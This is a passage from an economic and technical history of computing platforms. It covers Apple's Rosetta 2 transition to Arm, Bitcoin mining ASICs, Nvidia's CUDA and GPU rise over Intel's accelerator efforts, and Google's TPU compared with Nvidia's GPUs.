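Phones gave Arm's licensees the kind of sales volume that had paid for Intel's factories in the 1990s. Much of the manufacturing went to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which by 2020 had a better process than Intel. In June of that year Apple (2020) announced that it would move the Mac from Intel's processors to its own within about two years. The first, the M1, went on sale in November and used the same fast cores as that autumn's iPhone chip. This fits Bresnahan and Greenstein's concept of indirect entry well, since the new platform grew among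 buyers the leader did not serve and then entered the leader's market.

Mac owners had x86 programs, so Apple needed a translator. It called the translator Rosetta 2, after the software it had used in its move from PowerPC processors to Intel's. According to Apple, Rosetta 2 translates most programs from x86 to Arm before they run and stores the result for reuse. It translates code that a program creates while running, as web browsers do, as it goes. The translation stays close to one Arm instruction for each x86 instruction. *Why Rosetta 2 Is Fast* (2022), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes an analysis in which the code of one database program grew only by a factor of 1.64, from 1.05 to 1.72 megabytes.

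Apple also changed the chip to suit the translator. Suppose one core writes a message to memory and then sets a flag to show that the message is ready. On x86, any core that sees the flag will also see the message. An Arm chip may let the flag become visible first, so Arm programs contain extra instructions wherever the order matters. x86 programs don't contain them, so to be safe a translator has to add them around ordinary memory accesses, which is slow. Apple's chips have a setting that makes a core follow the x86 rule instead. In *Arm Weak Memory Consistency on Apple Silicon*, Khayet and Morrison (2026) ran 49 applications both ways and found that most were no more than 3% slower under the x86 rule. Seven slowed down badly, but they traced this to quirks in Apple's circuits rather than to the rule itself.

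In early benchmarks, translated programs ran at 78 to 79% of the M1's native speed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Silicon M1 Emulating x86 is Still Faster Than Every Other Mac* (2020). On a single core, that was still faster than any Intel Mac. At 78%, a new chip has to run native code about 1.3 times as fast as the old one for translated programs to run as fast as before, and the M1 did. Transmeta's Crusoe had also relied on translation, but its hardware was not fast enough to make up for the slowdown.

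Translators from firms that do not control the chip do worse. Chen, McGowan and Franz (2026), in *ElevatorII*, report that their own translator and Box64, which they call the fastest of its kind, take about 2.5 times as long as native Arm programs on a set of standard tests. A chip would have to be about 2.5 times as fast as its rival to make up for that. The comparison with the M1 is rough because the tests differ. AI may narrow the gap. In *Guaranteed Guess* (2025), a language model translated x86 programs into Arm code that matched native speed and ran 1.73 times as fast as the same programs under Rosetta. But the programs needed only about a megabyte of memory, and a language model's translation of a large application would be much harder to check.

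Good software translation eased the Mac's move to Arm, and Apple could make the move compulsory because it controlled the whole product. Within a few years, anyone buying a new Mac had to take an Arm processor, and developers could see that they had to recompile. Apple also set an end date. *Reminder* (Washenko, 2026) confirmed that macOS 27, the 2026 version, does not run on Intel Macs. macOS 27 is also the last version with full Rosetta support. After that, according to Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment*, only a part of Rosetta will remain, for old games. Microsoft has offered Windows for Arm since 2012 but could not force a switch, because PC makers choose their own processors and most kept buying x86. Macs were under a tenth of PC sales in 2020, so Intel kept its lead in PCs despite losing Apple as a customer.

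### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in January 2009, pays people to guess numbers. A miner takes a summary of recent transactions, adds a trial number and puts the result through SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, twice. If the output is below a threshold, the miner adds those transactions to the shared record as a block and collects new bitcoins. The only known method is to keep trying, and no guess depends on any other. Every 2,016 blocks the system adjusts the threshold so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing.

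*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes four kinds of mining chip. Miners started with ordinary processors, moved to GPUs in September 2010, and in June 2011 began to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. The first ASICs, which could only mine, arrived in January 2013. The last column of the table below divides power by speed in gigahashes (billions of guesses) a second. Taylor does not give the processor's power, so the table uses Intel's rating of 130 watts.

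| Example | Miners used this type from | Gigahashes a second | Watts per gigahash a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor (Intel i7-990X) | January 2009 | 0.033 | about 3,900 |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | September 2010 | 0.675 | about 300 |
| FPGA (board with four chips) | June 2011 | 0.86 | 45 to 70 |
| First ASICs (ASICMiner) | January 2013 | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Second-wave ASIC (BitFury) | mid-2013 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
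| Machine with 189 ASICs (Bitmain S9) | by 2017 | 13,500 | 0.1 |

ASICMiner's chip used a manufacturing process about a decade old, yet it was 40 times as efficient as a GPU made on a modern one. If GPUs had doubled in efficiency every two years, they would have needed more than ten years to catch up, and by then ASICs would have improved too. The chip gained its efficiency by leaving out everything mining did not need. SHA-256 has 64 rounds, and a typical mining chip gave each one its own circuit, so that a new guess could enter on every clock cycle.

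The companies that developed these Bitcoin-mining chips were tiny. ASICMiner's three founders started in July 2012, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online in August, and had working boards by the end of January 2013. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas firm that had sold FPGA miners, used advance orders to pay for its chip, including about $500,000 for the masks that print the circuit. Taylor (2013) says in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* that the newcomers' machines were orders of magnitude better than anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could supply.

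Speed of delivery decided which newcomers lasted. Because rivals kept adding machines, a miner's share of the fixed reward shrank quickly, and at the average rate of growth a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Butterfly Labs' chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, and the firm took almost a year to clear its orders. HashFast's and CoinTerra's chips were more advanced than BitFury's but came out a few months later, and both firms went out of business. By 2017 there had been more than 37 attempts at a mining ASIC, and the main survivors Taylor could identify were BitFury and Bitmain.

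The leaders had little reason to compete for this market in early 2013. Avalon, another early ASIC firm, priced its first machine at $1,299 or 108 bitcoins, which values a bitcoin at about $12. Miners worldwide were earning 3,600 bitcoins a day, or about $16 million a year at that price. By July 2017 they were earning about $1.6 billion a year, and the newcomers had four years of experience. Intel released a mining chip in 2022 and dropped it a year later.

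### How far AI resembles mining

In both phones and mining, the leader's software library was of no use to the buyer, but newcomers had to supply very different things in the two markets. A phone needed an operating system, apps, a modem and a network operator's approval, which only large companies could put together. The core of Taylor's mining program, by contrast, is a three-line loop. A customer could replace a GPU with an ASIC in an afternoon and keep nothing from the old machine, so a startup with $160,000 could take the market within about two and a half years of the first GPU miners.

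AI shares some of these features. Matrix multiplication, like Bitcoin's guessing, splits easily among many circuits, and data-centre operators spend enough on it that a custom chip can pay for itself. Taylor himself drew the comparison with Google's neural-network chips, and *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for building chips around a few enormous workloads.

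But AI models change every year, whereas SHA-256 has not changed since Bitcoin began. Suppose a specialised chip runs matrix multiplication 20 times as fast as a GPU, and a new kind of model spends 10% of its GPU time on an operation the chip was not built for. If an ordinary processor beside the chip handles that operation at the GPU's speed, the whole job takes 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 0.145 of the GPU's time, so the specialised chip is only about 7 times as fast overall. If the ordinary processor is ten times slower than the GPU at that operation, the job takes 0.045 + 1 = 1.045 of the GPU's time, and the GPU is slightly faster. A chip takes two or three years to design and sell, so the designer has to guess what models will need by then. Startups that build a chip for a single AI model depend most on that guess.

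A Bitcoin mining chip also needs almost no memory, since it only takes in a guess and returns an answer, whereas an AI chip has to fetch billions of stored numbers. Another currency, Ethereum, suggests how much this matters. Its designers chose a mining function that constantly read from a table of more than a gigabyte, so that miners needed the kind of fast memory GPUs already had. Bitmain sold an ASIC for it from 2018, but GPUs remained in wide use until Ethereum ended mining in 2022.

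*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* suggests that a new type of model that runs poorly on GPUs could do to CUDA what phones did to x86. That is possible, but a change of model would usually hurt more specialised chips first. A GPU can run a new operation as soon as someone writes a kernel for it, which gives Nvidia an advantage over makers of more specialised chips as long as models keep changing.

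The phone case looks more threatening to Nvidia than the mining case. Nvidia's largest customers are few and rich, and some of them design their own chips, as Apple and Samsung did. A company that also writes the software those chips run, as Apple does for the Mac, can decide for itself when to switch to them.

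## How GPUs took AI computing from Intel, 1999 to 2025

When companies began to spend heavily on AI, most of the money went to Nvidia, although Intel had looked much safer in data centres than in phones. In the mid-2010s Intel's x86 chips ran nearly all the world's servers, and those companies had years of x86 software on them. Daily Sabah's *Intel reportedly skipped OpenAI investment, falling behind peers* (2024) cites Reuters' forecasts that 2024 sales would be $13.9 billion for Intel's whole data-centre business and $105.9 billion for Nvidia's.

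### How a GPU differs from a CPU

A CPU (central processing unit), the ordinary processor in a PC or server, is designed to finish one task quickly. Much of its silicon goes to caches and to circuits that predict branches and reorder instructions, so that a program seldom has to wait for memory. A GPU is designed to draw images, such as those in a game, where the colours of a million or more pixels must be computed many times a second and each pixel can be computed independently. The GPU therefore has many simple arithmetic units, and when one group of threads is waiting for data from memory, the hardware switches to another group that is ready.

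Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, give the details of two chips from the period:

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4 | 30 |
| Numbers each core handles at once | 4 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Threads the chip can keep active | 8 | 30,720 |
| Peak arithmetic, billions of operations a second | 102 | 933 |
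| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 32 | 141 |
| Main on-chip memory | 8 MB, shared by all cores | 16 KB per core |

The GPU's advantage depends on having thousands of independent calculations to run at once. A program that must run one step at a time uses a single slow thread and leaves the rest of the chip idle.

### From graphics to CUDA

Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999, the first chip the company sold as a GPU, used fixed circuits to calculate the geometry and lighting of a scene, so game developers could set the inputs but not change the calculation. The GeForce 3 of 2001 let them replace some of the steps with short programs called shaders, and within two years shaders could use floating-point numbers throughout.

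Researchers soon tried to use this arithmetic for other work, but they had to express their problems as graphics. They stored the data as an image, wrote the calculation as a shader, told the card to draw a rectangle, and read the answers from the colours of the pixels. At Stanford, Ian Buck and colleagues wrote Brook, a language that did this conversion automatically. Buck went to Nvidia and helped create CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 and released in 2007. The chip it came with, the GeForce 8800, had one kind of arithmetic unit that could run any shader or an ordinary program, and its threads could write to any address in memory.

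A common small task in scientific computing is to multiply every number in a list by a constant and add the result to a second list. In C, a loop does it one element at a time:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
```

In CUDA, the programmer writes what one thread does and then starts as many threads as there are elements:

```c
__global__ void saxpy(int n, float a, float *x, float *y) {
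    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) y[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
}

saxpy<<<n/256 + 1, 256>>>(n, a, x, y);
```

Each thread computes its index, i, and processes that element. The last line starts the threads in blocks of 256, and the "if" keeps any spare threads idle. The hardware assigns each block to a free core, so the same program runs on a cheap card with two cores or an expensive one with thirty. Nvidia's compiler also produces code for a virtual chip, which the card's driver translates for the real one. This let Nvidia change its instruction set with each generation without breaking customers' programs.

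CUDA earned little at first, but Nvidia built support for it into every GeForce card from the 8800 on, so gamers paid for circuits that most of them never used. Nvidia's revenue fell by about a sixth in the year to January 2009 and it made a loss, though the recession and a batch of faulty laptop chips explain much of that.

Nvidia had reasons to persist. Intel and AMD were building graphics into their processors and taking over the cheap end of the graphics-card market. Peddie (2022), in *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt*, writes that Nvidia and its rival ATI hoped computing would make up for the slow growth in graphics. Nvidia had no licence to make x86 processors, so it could not offer a similar combined chip. It also had no processor sales to lose, so Arrow's replacement effect did not hold it back. Because Nvidia put CUDA in every card, a student with a gaming PC could learn it, and anyone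 who wrote a CUDA program could expect other people to own a card that ran it. Sales to gamers funded the platform as it grew, much as sales to laboratories had funded DEC's.

### Intel tests the hundredfold claims

By 2010, published studies claimed that GPUs ran some programs between 10 and 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. Lee and eleven colleagues at Intel suspected that many of these studies had compared carefully tuned GPU code with poorly tuned CPU code. They ran 14 kernels from science, finance, databases and games on Intel's Core i7-960 CPU and Nvidia's GTX280 GPU, tuning each kernel for both chips or using the best existing version.

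The tuning made the CPU code much faster. Splitting the work among the CPU's four cores made most kernels three to four times as fast, and rearranging data to fit the cache sped up sorting and searching by another three to five times. An earlier study had found that a GPU ran a fluid simulation 114 times as fast as a CPU. With both versions tuned, the GPU was 5 times as fast.

Over all 14 kernels the GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. That figure matches a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extremes, while a simple average of the published results comes to about 3.6. The range was wide:

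| Kernel | GPU's speed relative to the CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection in games | 14.9 | The GPU's texture circuits do the look-ups |
| Smoothing an image while keeping its edges | 5.7 | The GPU has circuits for exponentials |
| Fluid simulation | 5.0 | Memory bandwidth |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9 | Arithmetic speed |
| Multiplying a mostly empty matrix by a list | 1.9 | The data overflow the GPU's small on-chip memory |
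| Sorting | 0.8 | The work suits wide vector units badly |
| Game physics | 0.5 | The GPU's threads are slow to synchronise |

Critics noted Intel's obvious interest in the result. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, pointed out that the GTX280 was two years old and two generations behind, while the Intel chip was recent. That is a fair objection to the 2.5-fold figure, but two generations of GPUs do not explain the 40-fold gap between it and the hundredfold claims. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) compared Intel's paper with one from a Georgia Tech group that had no Intel product to defend and reached a similar view the same month. In the Georgia Tech paper, Richard Vuduc and four colleagues tuned three scientific computations with equal care on both kinds of chip and found that two quad-core CPUs roughly matched one or two GPUs.

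### Why a small lead was enough

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The network's five guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The three had trained it for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, with kernels written in CUDA. Within a few years neural networks had taken over image and speech recognition, and they kept getting bigger.

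An average over 14 kernels is a poor guide to neural network performance, because neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and closely related operations. In Intel's own measurements, the GPU was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication. At that ratio, a six-day training run takes 23 days on the same number of CPUs, so a researcher testing designs one at a time can try 4 in three months instead of 15. The study also compared one GPU with one CPU, but a PC with one CPU can run several graphics cards. With four, it could be up to 15 times as fast as with the CPU alone.

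Lee and colleagues left out the time it takes to copy data to the GPU's memory, and they warned that their GPU figures were therefore an upper limit. Many programs do fall short of that limit. But a neural network's millions of parameters stay in the GPU's memory from one training step to the next, and only the training examples have to be copied in, so neural networks come close to it.

Equal tuning of CPU and GPU code was also rare outside Intel's laboratory. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of kernels for neural networks. The programs most researchers used to build networks called it automatically, so researchers got the speed Nvidia's specialists had achieved without tuning kernels themselves. Intel released a comparable library for its CPUs about two years later. By then the gap in memory bandwidth, the hardware difference that mattered most for large networks, had widened. Nvidia's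 P100 of 2016 could read 732 gigabytes a second from memory, 9.5 times as much as Intel's best mainstream server chip of that year. The ratio for the two chips in the 2010 study was 4.4.

### OpenCL

Researchers who did not want to depend on Nvidia could use OpenCL, a shared standard for programming GPUs, CPUs and other chips. Apple proposed it, and the Khronos Group, an industry body that included AMD, Intel and Nvidia, published it in December 2008. An OpenCL kernel looks much like a CUDA kernel but can run on chips from any of these companies.

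OpenCL was harder to use than CUDA. A CUDA program can start a kernel in one line, but an OpenCL program had to find the chip, open a connection to it, compile the kernel's source code at run time, and pass each input in a separate call, which took dozens of lines. An OpenCL kernel tuned for one chip was also often slow on another, so portability saved less work than expected.

OpenCL also developed slowly. Nvidia could add a feature to CUDA whenever a new chip supported it, while competitors had to agree on each new OpenCL feature. Nvidia sat on the OpenCL committee but had little reason to help a standard that made its chips easier to replace, and it did not support the 2011 version until 2015. Apple itself abandoned OpenCL in 2018 for its own system, Metal. So few chipmakers had adopted the features added in the 2013 version that the 2020 version made most of them optional.

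OpenCL's lack of libraries probably hurt it most. Nvidia paid engineers to write cuDNN, and no company had the same interest in writing an equally good library for every company's chips. Bitcoin mining supports this explanation. Miners with AMD cards commonly used OpenCL, and it worked well for them because their whole program was one short kernel that needed no library.

### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

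Intel had started on its own rival to the GPU before CUDA existed. In 2005 Otellini suggested buying Nvidia for as much as $20 billion, according to a New York Times account cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's former CEO reportedly wanted to buy Nvidia for $20 billion*. The board resisted, partly because it worried about integrating Nvidia, and instead backed an internal project called Larrabee under Pat Gelsinger, who later became chief executive. According to Peddie, Intel's motive was financial, because GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips.

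Intel meant Larrabee to match a GPU's throughput with x86 cores. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) described a design exercise in which ten simple cores, each with a vector unit four times as wide, fit in the area and power of a CPU with two complex cores. The ten simple cores could do 160 vector operations per clock cycle, compared with 16 for the two complex ones, but would run a single thread at half the speed. Larrabee's own cores descended from the original Pentium. Microprocessor Report noted in 2008 that Intel hoped scientific programmers would welcome a chip that could use their x86 tools and source code.

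Apart from texture units and video output, Larrabee had almost no special graphics hardware and did in software what GPUs did in fixed circuits. In December 2009 Intel said that the chip and its software were both behind schedule, and in May 2010 it gave up on selling a Larrabee graphics card (Smith, 2010, *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU*). Later that year Intel's Tom Piazza said that the design was impractical and used too much power (PC Perspective, 2010, *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry*). Tom Forsyth, one of the engineers, gave a kinder account in a post described in *Intel Larrabee Post-Mortem by Tom Forsyth* (PC Perspective, 2016), saying that the software ran hundreds of games. The two accounts are compatible, because a chip can run games correctly and still have a design fault that makes it use too much power to compete.

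Larrabee was much better at the arithmetic AI would need. Peddie reports that in late 2009 Intel demonstrated a Larrabee chip, running slightly above its normal clock speed, that multiplied large matrices at a trillion operations a second. Nvidia's GTX280 reached 364 billion in Intel's study. Nvidia's next generation came out a few months later, so Intel's lead would have been short. Still, Intel could build a competitive chip for matrix multiplication three years before the ImageNet result.

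Intel turned the design into Xeon Phi, an accelerator for supercomputers that went on sale in 2012. According to Forsyth, the early boards were nearly identical to the graphics card but lacked the display connector. The hardware was capable: Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with 48,000 Xeon Phis, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016.

The x86 instruction set helped less than Intel had hoped. Perils of Parallel's *MIC and the Knights* (2011) describes a port that took one day to recompile and three more to make use of the vector units, which was work that x86 was supposed to spare the programmer. Code that ignores the vector unit uses one of its 16 lanes and reaches at most about 6% of the chip's peak speed. By 2012 the same effort in CUDA produced a program that ran on a $500 gaming card, while Xeon Phi cards cost over $2,000 and students didn't have them. When Intel cancelled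 its graphics card, it also lost the gamers who could have paid for the platform and the programmers who would have learned it at home. Xeon Phi's problems lay more in its software and the way Intel sold it than in the chip. Intel made a version for neural networks in 2017 and ended the line in 2020.

### Nervana, Habana and Gaudi

Four former executives told Reuters that for more than two decades Intel had believed CPUs could build and run AI models better than other chips. One person said Intel's engineers found the GPU's design "ugly". By 2016 Intel was hedging against being wrong, and it bought Nervana Systems, a startup whose chip resembled Google's TPU. Reuters put the price at $408 million and Fortune (2024) at $350 million.

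Nervana's first chips for customers came out in late 2019, more than three years after Intel bought the company, and Fortune says that Nvidia had already overtaken them. Meta was among the interested customers. About a month after the launch, Intel bought a second startup, the Israeli firm Habana Labs, for $2 billion, and in 2020 it closed the Nervana project. The delay was a failure of execution, but Intel's management ended the project before anyone could find out whether a second generation would sell. Any customer that had begun to port its models to Nervana's chips had wasted the work.

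Habana's accelerator, Gaudi, lasted longer. Intel said Gaudi beat Nvidia's chips on some tests, and sold a second generation from 2022 and a third from 2024. Gelsinger set a 2024 sales target of $500 million, about half of one per cent of the revenue analysts expected from Nvidia's data-centre business. Intel missed the target, and Gelsinger blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and "software ease of use", according to Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets*.

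Software was a weakness for Intel, but AMD's results suggest that it was not the only reason Intel's AI-chip efforts stalled. AMD also lacked CUDA, yet in the same quarter it raised its forecast for AI-chip sales by as much as Intel had hoped to sell in the entire year, according to CRN's *Intel’s AI Chip Efforts Stall As AMD Gets A Boost Against Nvidia*. AMD had been developing one software system for its data-centre GPUs since 2016, and buyers could expect it to still exist when they needed their next chips.

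Alongside Gaudi, Intel was developing a data-centre GPU, Ponte Vecchio, which it had announced in 2019. The chip needed three manufacturing processes, was expensive to make and was slower than Nvidia's chips, so its faults were mostly in the design. Gelsinger shelved it in 2024. Intel planned to replace both lines with Falcon Shores, a programmable GPU that used some Gaudi technology. Because Gaudi was an ASIC, its customers could see in advance that they would have to move to a different kind of chip. Michelle Johnston Holthaus, one of Intel's two interim chief executives after Gelsinger left, told investors in December 2024 that Gaudi would not help Intel "get to the masses" (CRN, *Intel Cancels Falcon Shores AI Chip To Focus On ‘Rack-Scale Solution’*). In January 2025 she announced that Intel would keep Falcon Shores as a test chip and not sell it. She admitted that Intel was not yet taking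 part in the cloud AI market "in a meaningful way" (Fortune, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*, 2025). Nobody outside Intel can judge the chip itself, which Intel withdrew as part of a shift to selling complete racks.

| Accelerator | On sale | What customers had to write for |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon Phi | 2012 to 2020 | x86 with its own vector instructions |
| Nervana | 2019 to 2020 | Nervana's software |
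| Gaudi | 2019 onwards | Habana's software |
| Ponte Vecchio | 2023 to 2024 | Intel's GPU software |
| Falcon Shores | Never | Intel's GPU software, with parts of Gaudi |

A customer who bought each of Intel's accelerators would have written kernels for four incompatible kinds of chip in about eleven years. IBM's mainframes and Intel's PC chips changed just as much internally but kept their instruction sets. Intel had no equivalent to preserve in accelerators, so each new chip meant starting again.

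Intel had some of the complementary assets that Teece described, including factories and a sales force that reached every large server buyer. The startups it bought had neither. But Intel had no library of tuned kernels for the startups' chips, and the startups had not had time to build one. An acquisition absorbs a breakthrough only if the buyer can supply what the seller lacks. Intel could also no longer use its usual alternative of outpacing a rival through better manufacturing, because TSMC, whose factories had overtaken Intel's, made Nvidia's data-centre chips.

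Intel's reluctance to accept low margins also held it back, as it had with the iPhone. In 2017 and 2018 it discussed buying 15% of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, for $1 billion, and a further 15% in return for hardware at cost. Intel did not make the deal. Reuters' sources said that Bob Swan, who became chief executive in 2018, did not expect generative AI to reach the market soon enough to repay the money, and that the data-centre division did not want to make products at cost. OpenAI wanted to depend less on Nvidia, and it might have become the customer that Nervana and Gaudi most needed, a demanding one whose engineers wrote their own software.

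Intel has since settled on GPUs. In October 2026 it gave details of Crescent Island, a card for running trained models that holds up to 480 gigabytes of memory and uses the same software as Intel's other GPUs. Customers were due to receive samples in the second half of the year. *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Gaudi 3 was still on sale. Jaguar Shores, the GPU Intel had promised in place of Falcon Shores, remained a longer-term project.

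## Google's TPU and Nvidia's answer, 2013 to 2022

Nvidia's strongest rival in AI chips began as one of its customers. Google began discussing in 2006 whether to put GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs in its data centres, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity in its ordinary servers. But in 2013, Google estimated the demand if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech. AIwire (2017) quotes Norm Jouppi, who led the chip project that followed, as saying that Google would have had to double the number of its data centres.

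Google bought GPUs to train its networks and started a rushed project to build an ASIC for inference. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the target as ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The team tried FPGAs first but found them slower than GPUs. It then designed, tested and installed the TPU in 15 months, though an ASIC usually takes several years. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) reports that the first chips from the factory went into service without corrections. To save time, the engineers put the TPU on a card that fits a server's disk slot and had the server's CPU send it instructions.

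### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

Reading numbers from memory uses far more energy than multiplying them. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory on the chip and 640 from separate memory chips.

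A systolic array saves energy by reading each number once and using it many times. The idea dates from the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten it, as Jouppi (2025) recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era*. The array is a grid of cells, each holding one weight, a number the network learned in training. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right on every clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the running total from the cell above, and passes the new total to the cell below.

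Suppose the weights are 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, and the input matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The top cells receive the input's first column, 1 and then 3. The bottom cells receive the second column, 2 and then 4, one cycle later, so that each input arrives with the total it contributes to.

| Clock cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
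|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The totals that leave the bottom cells form the product, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A processor that fetched both numbers for each of the eight multiplications would make 16 reads. The array makes eight, one for each input and each weight. The saving grows with the size of the grid. The first TPU's grid was 256 by 256 cells, so each input was used in 256 multiplications, and the weights stayed in place while a batch of inputs passed through. The cells also needed no instructions of their own, and control circuits took up only 2% of the chip.

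Each of the 65,536 cells did two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, and the chip ran at 700 MHz:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The chip could hold so many multipliers because they handled only 8-bit whole numbers. Training in those years used floating-point numbers, but a finished network usually gives almost the same answers after software rounds each number to one of 256 levels, which is called quantization. An 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Jouppi and colleagues took that figure from a 2016 talk by Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, so he understood the advantage as well as Google did.

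### What Google measured

Google revealed the TPU in May 2016 and published measurements in April 2017. Jouppi and colleagues chose six networks that represented 95% of the inference in Google's data centres. Two were perceptrons, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next (61% of TPU use). Two were LSTMs, which handle sequences such as speech (29%), and two were convolutional networks, which mostly handle images (5%). The team ran all six on a TPU, on an 18-core Intel server CPU from the Haswell generation, and on one of the two GPUs on Nvidia's K80 card.

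| | Intel Haswell | Nvidia K80 (one GPU) | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillions of operations a second | 1.3 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Size of numbers | 32-bit | 32-bit | 8-bit |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Speed on the six networks, geometric mean | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Speed weighted by Google's actual use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

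Google summed this up as 15 to 30 times faster, meaning about 15 times faster than the GPU and 30 times faster than the CPU, both weighted by use. Its claim of 30 to 80 times the performance per watt likewise combines 29 times the GPU's with 83 times the CPU's. Those efficiency figures exclude the power used by the server that hosts the accelerator. With the server included, the TPU delivered 14 to 16 times the GPU's performance per watt and 17 to 34 times the CPU's. Its speed advantage over the GPU varied much more between individual networks, from none on one LSTM to 60 times on one perceptron.

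Limits on response time explain part of the GPU's poor performance. GPUs work best on large batches of requests, but a user who has just spoken to a phone can't wait for a batch to fill. One of the perceptrons had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. To stay near that limit, the GPU could take only 16 requests at a time, which held it to 37% of its top speed. The TPU took 200 at a time and ran at 80% of its top speed. It had no caches, branch prediction or instruction reordering, so its running time hardly varied and Google could plan around it.

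Slow memory was the TPU's main weakness. The same perceptron does 200 multiply-adds for every byte of weights fetched, and the TPU could fetch 34 billion bytes a second. That limited the chip to 6.8 trillion multiply-adds, or 13.6 trillion operations, a second, about 15% of its peak. Google measured 12.3 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed and added about 10 watts.

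The comparison with Intel suffers from unequal tuning, a flaw Lee and colleagues had found in earlier GPU studies. Google had an 8-bit CPU version of only one network, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast as the 32-bit version. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt over the CPU would have been 12 to 24 times instead of 41 to 83. That lead is still large, but much closer to the TPU's lead over the GPU.

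### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia complained that Google had picked an old GPU to compare with its TPU. In The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Ian Buck, by then head of Nvidia's accelerated computing business, said the company had designed the K80's architecture, Kepler, in 2009 for scientific computing. He said the P40, which came out in 2016, was 20 times as fast at AI. Huang made the same point in a blog post, and HEXUS gives his figure as 26 times.

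The objection is fair to Nvidia's engineers but does not undermine Google's decision, because Google compared the TPU with what it could have bought. Kepler was an old architecture, but the K80 card went on sale only in November 2014, shortly before Google installed its TPUs, and Amazon chose it for a new cloud service as late as September 2016. Google also ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because they lacked the error protection it required of server memory.

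Nvidia also ran its own test, in which the P40 handled twice as many requests as the TPU with a 10-millisecond latency limit. But the test used GoogLeNet, an image network of a kind that made up 5% of Google's work. The Next Platform's figure for the TPU, 280,000 requests a second, also matches Google's measurement of the chip running a perceptron, so the P40 and TPU figures seem to come from different networks. Even if the result is right, the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so the P40 did about 40% less work per watt of rated power.

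Nvidia's smaller P4 was a better match for the TPU. It had the same 75-watt rating and cost around $2,100. The Next Platform calculated that it would have roughly equalled the TPU if it reached the same share of its peak speed as the P40. But Nvidia announced both cards in September 2016, more than a year after Google needed an answer to its voice-search problem, and made them on a newer manufacturing process than the TPU's.

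### What went into Nvidia's GPUs

The P4 and P40 were Nvidia's first data-centre cards for inference with 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia announced them on 13 September 2016 (Smith, 2016, *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P40 & Tesla P4*), four months after Google revealed the TPU. Nvidia could not have designed the chips in four months, so it must have chosen 8-bit arithmetic before Google's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* attributes most of the P40's gain over the K80 to 8-bit arithmetic.

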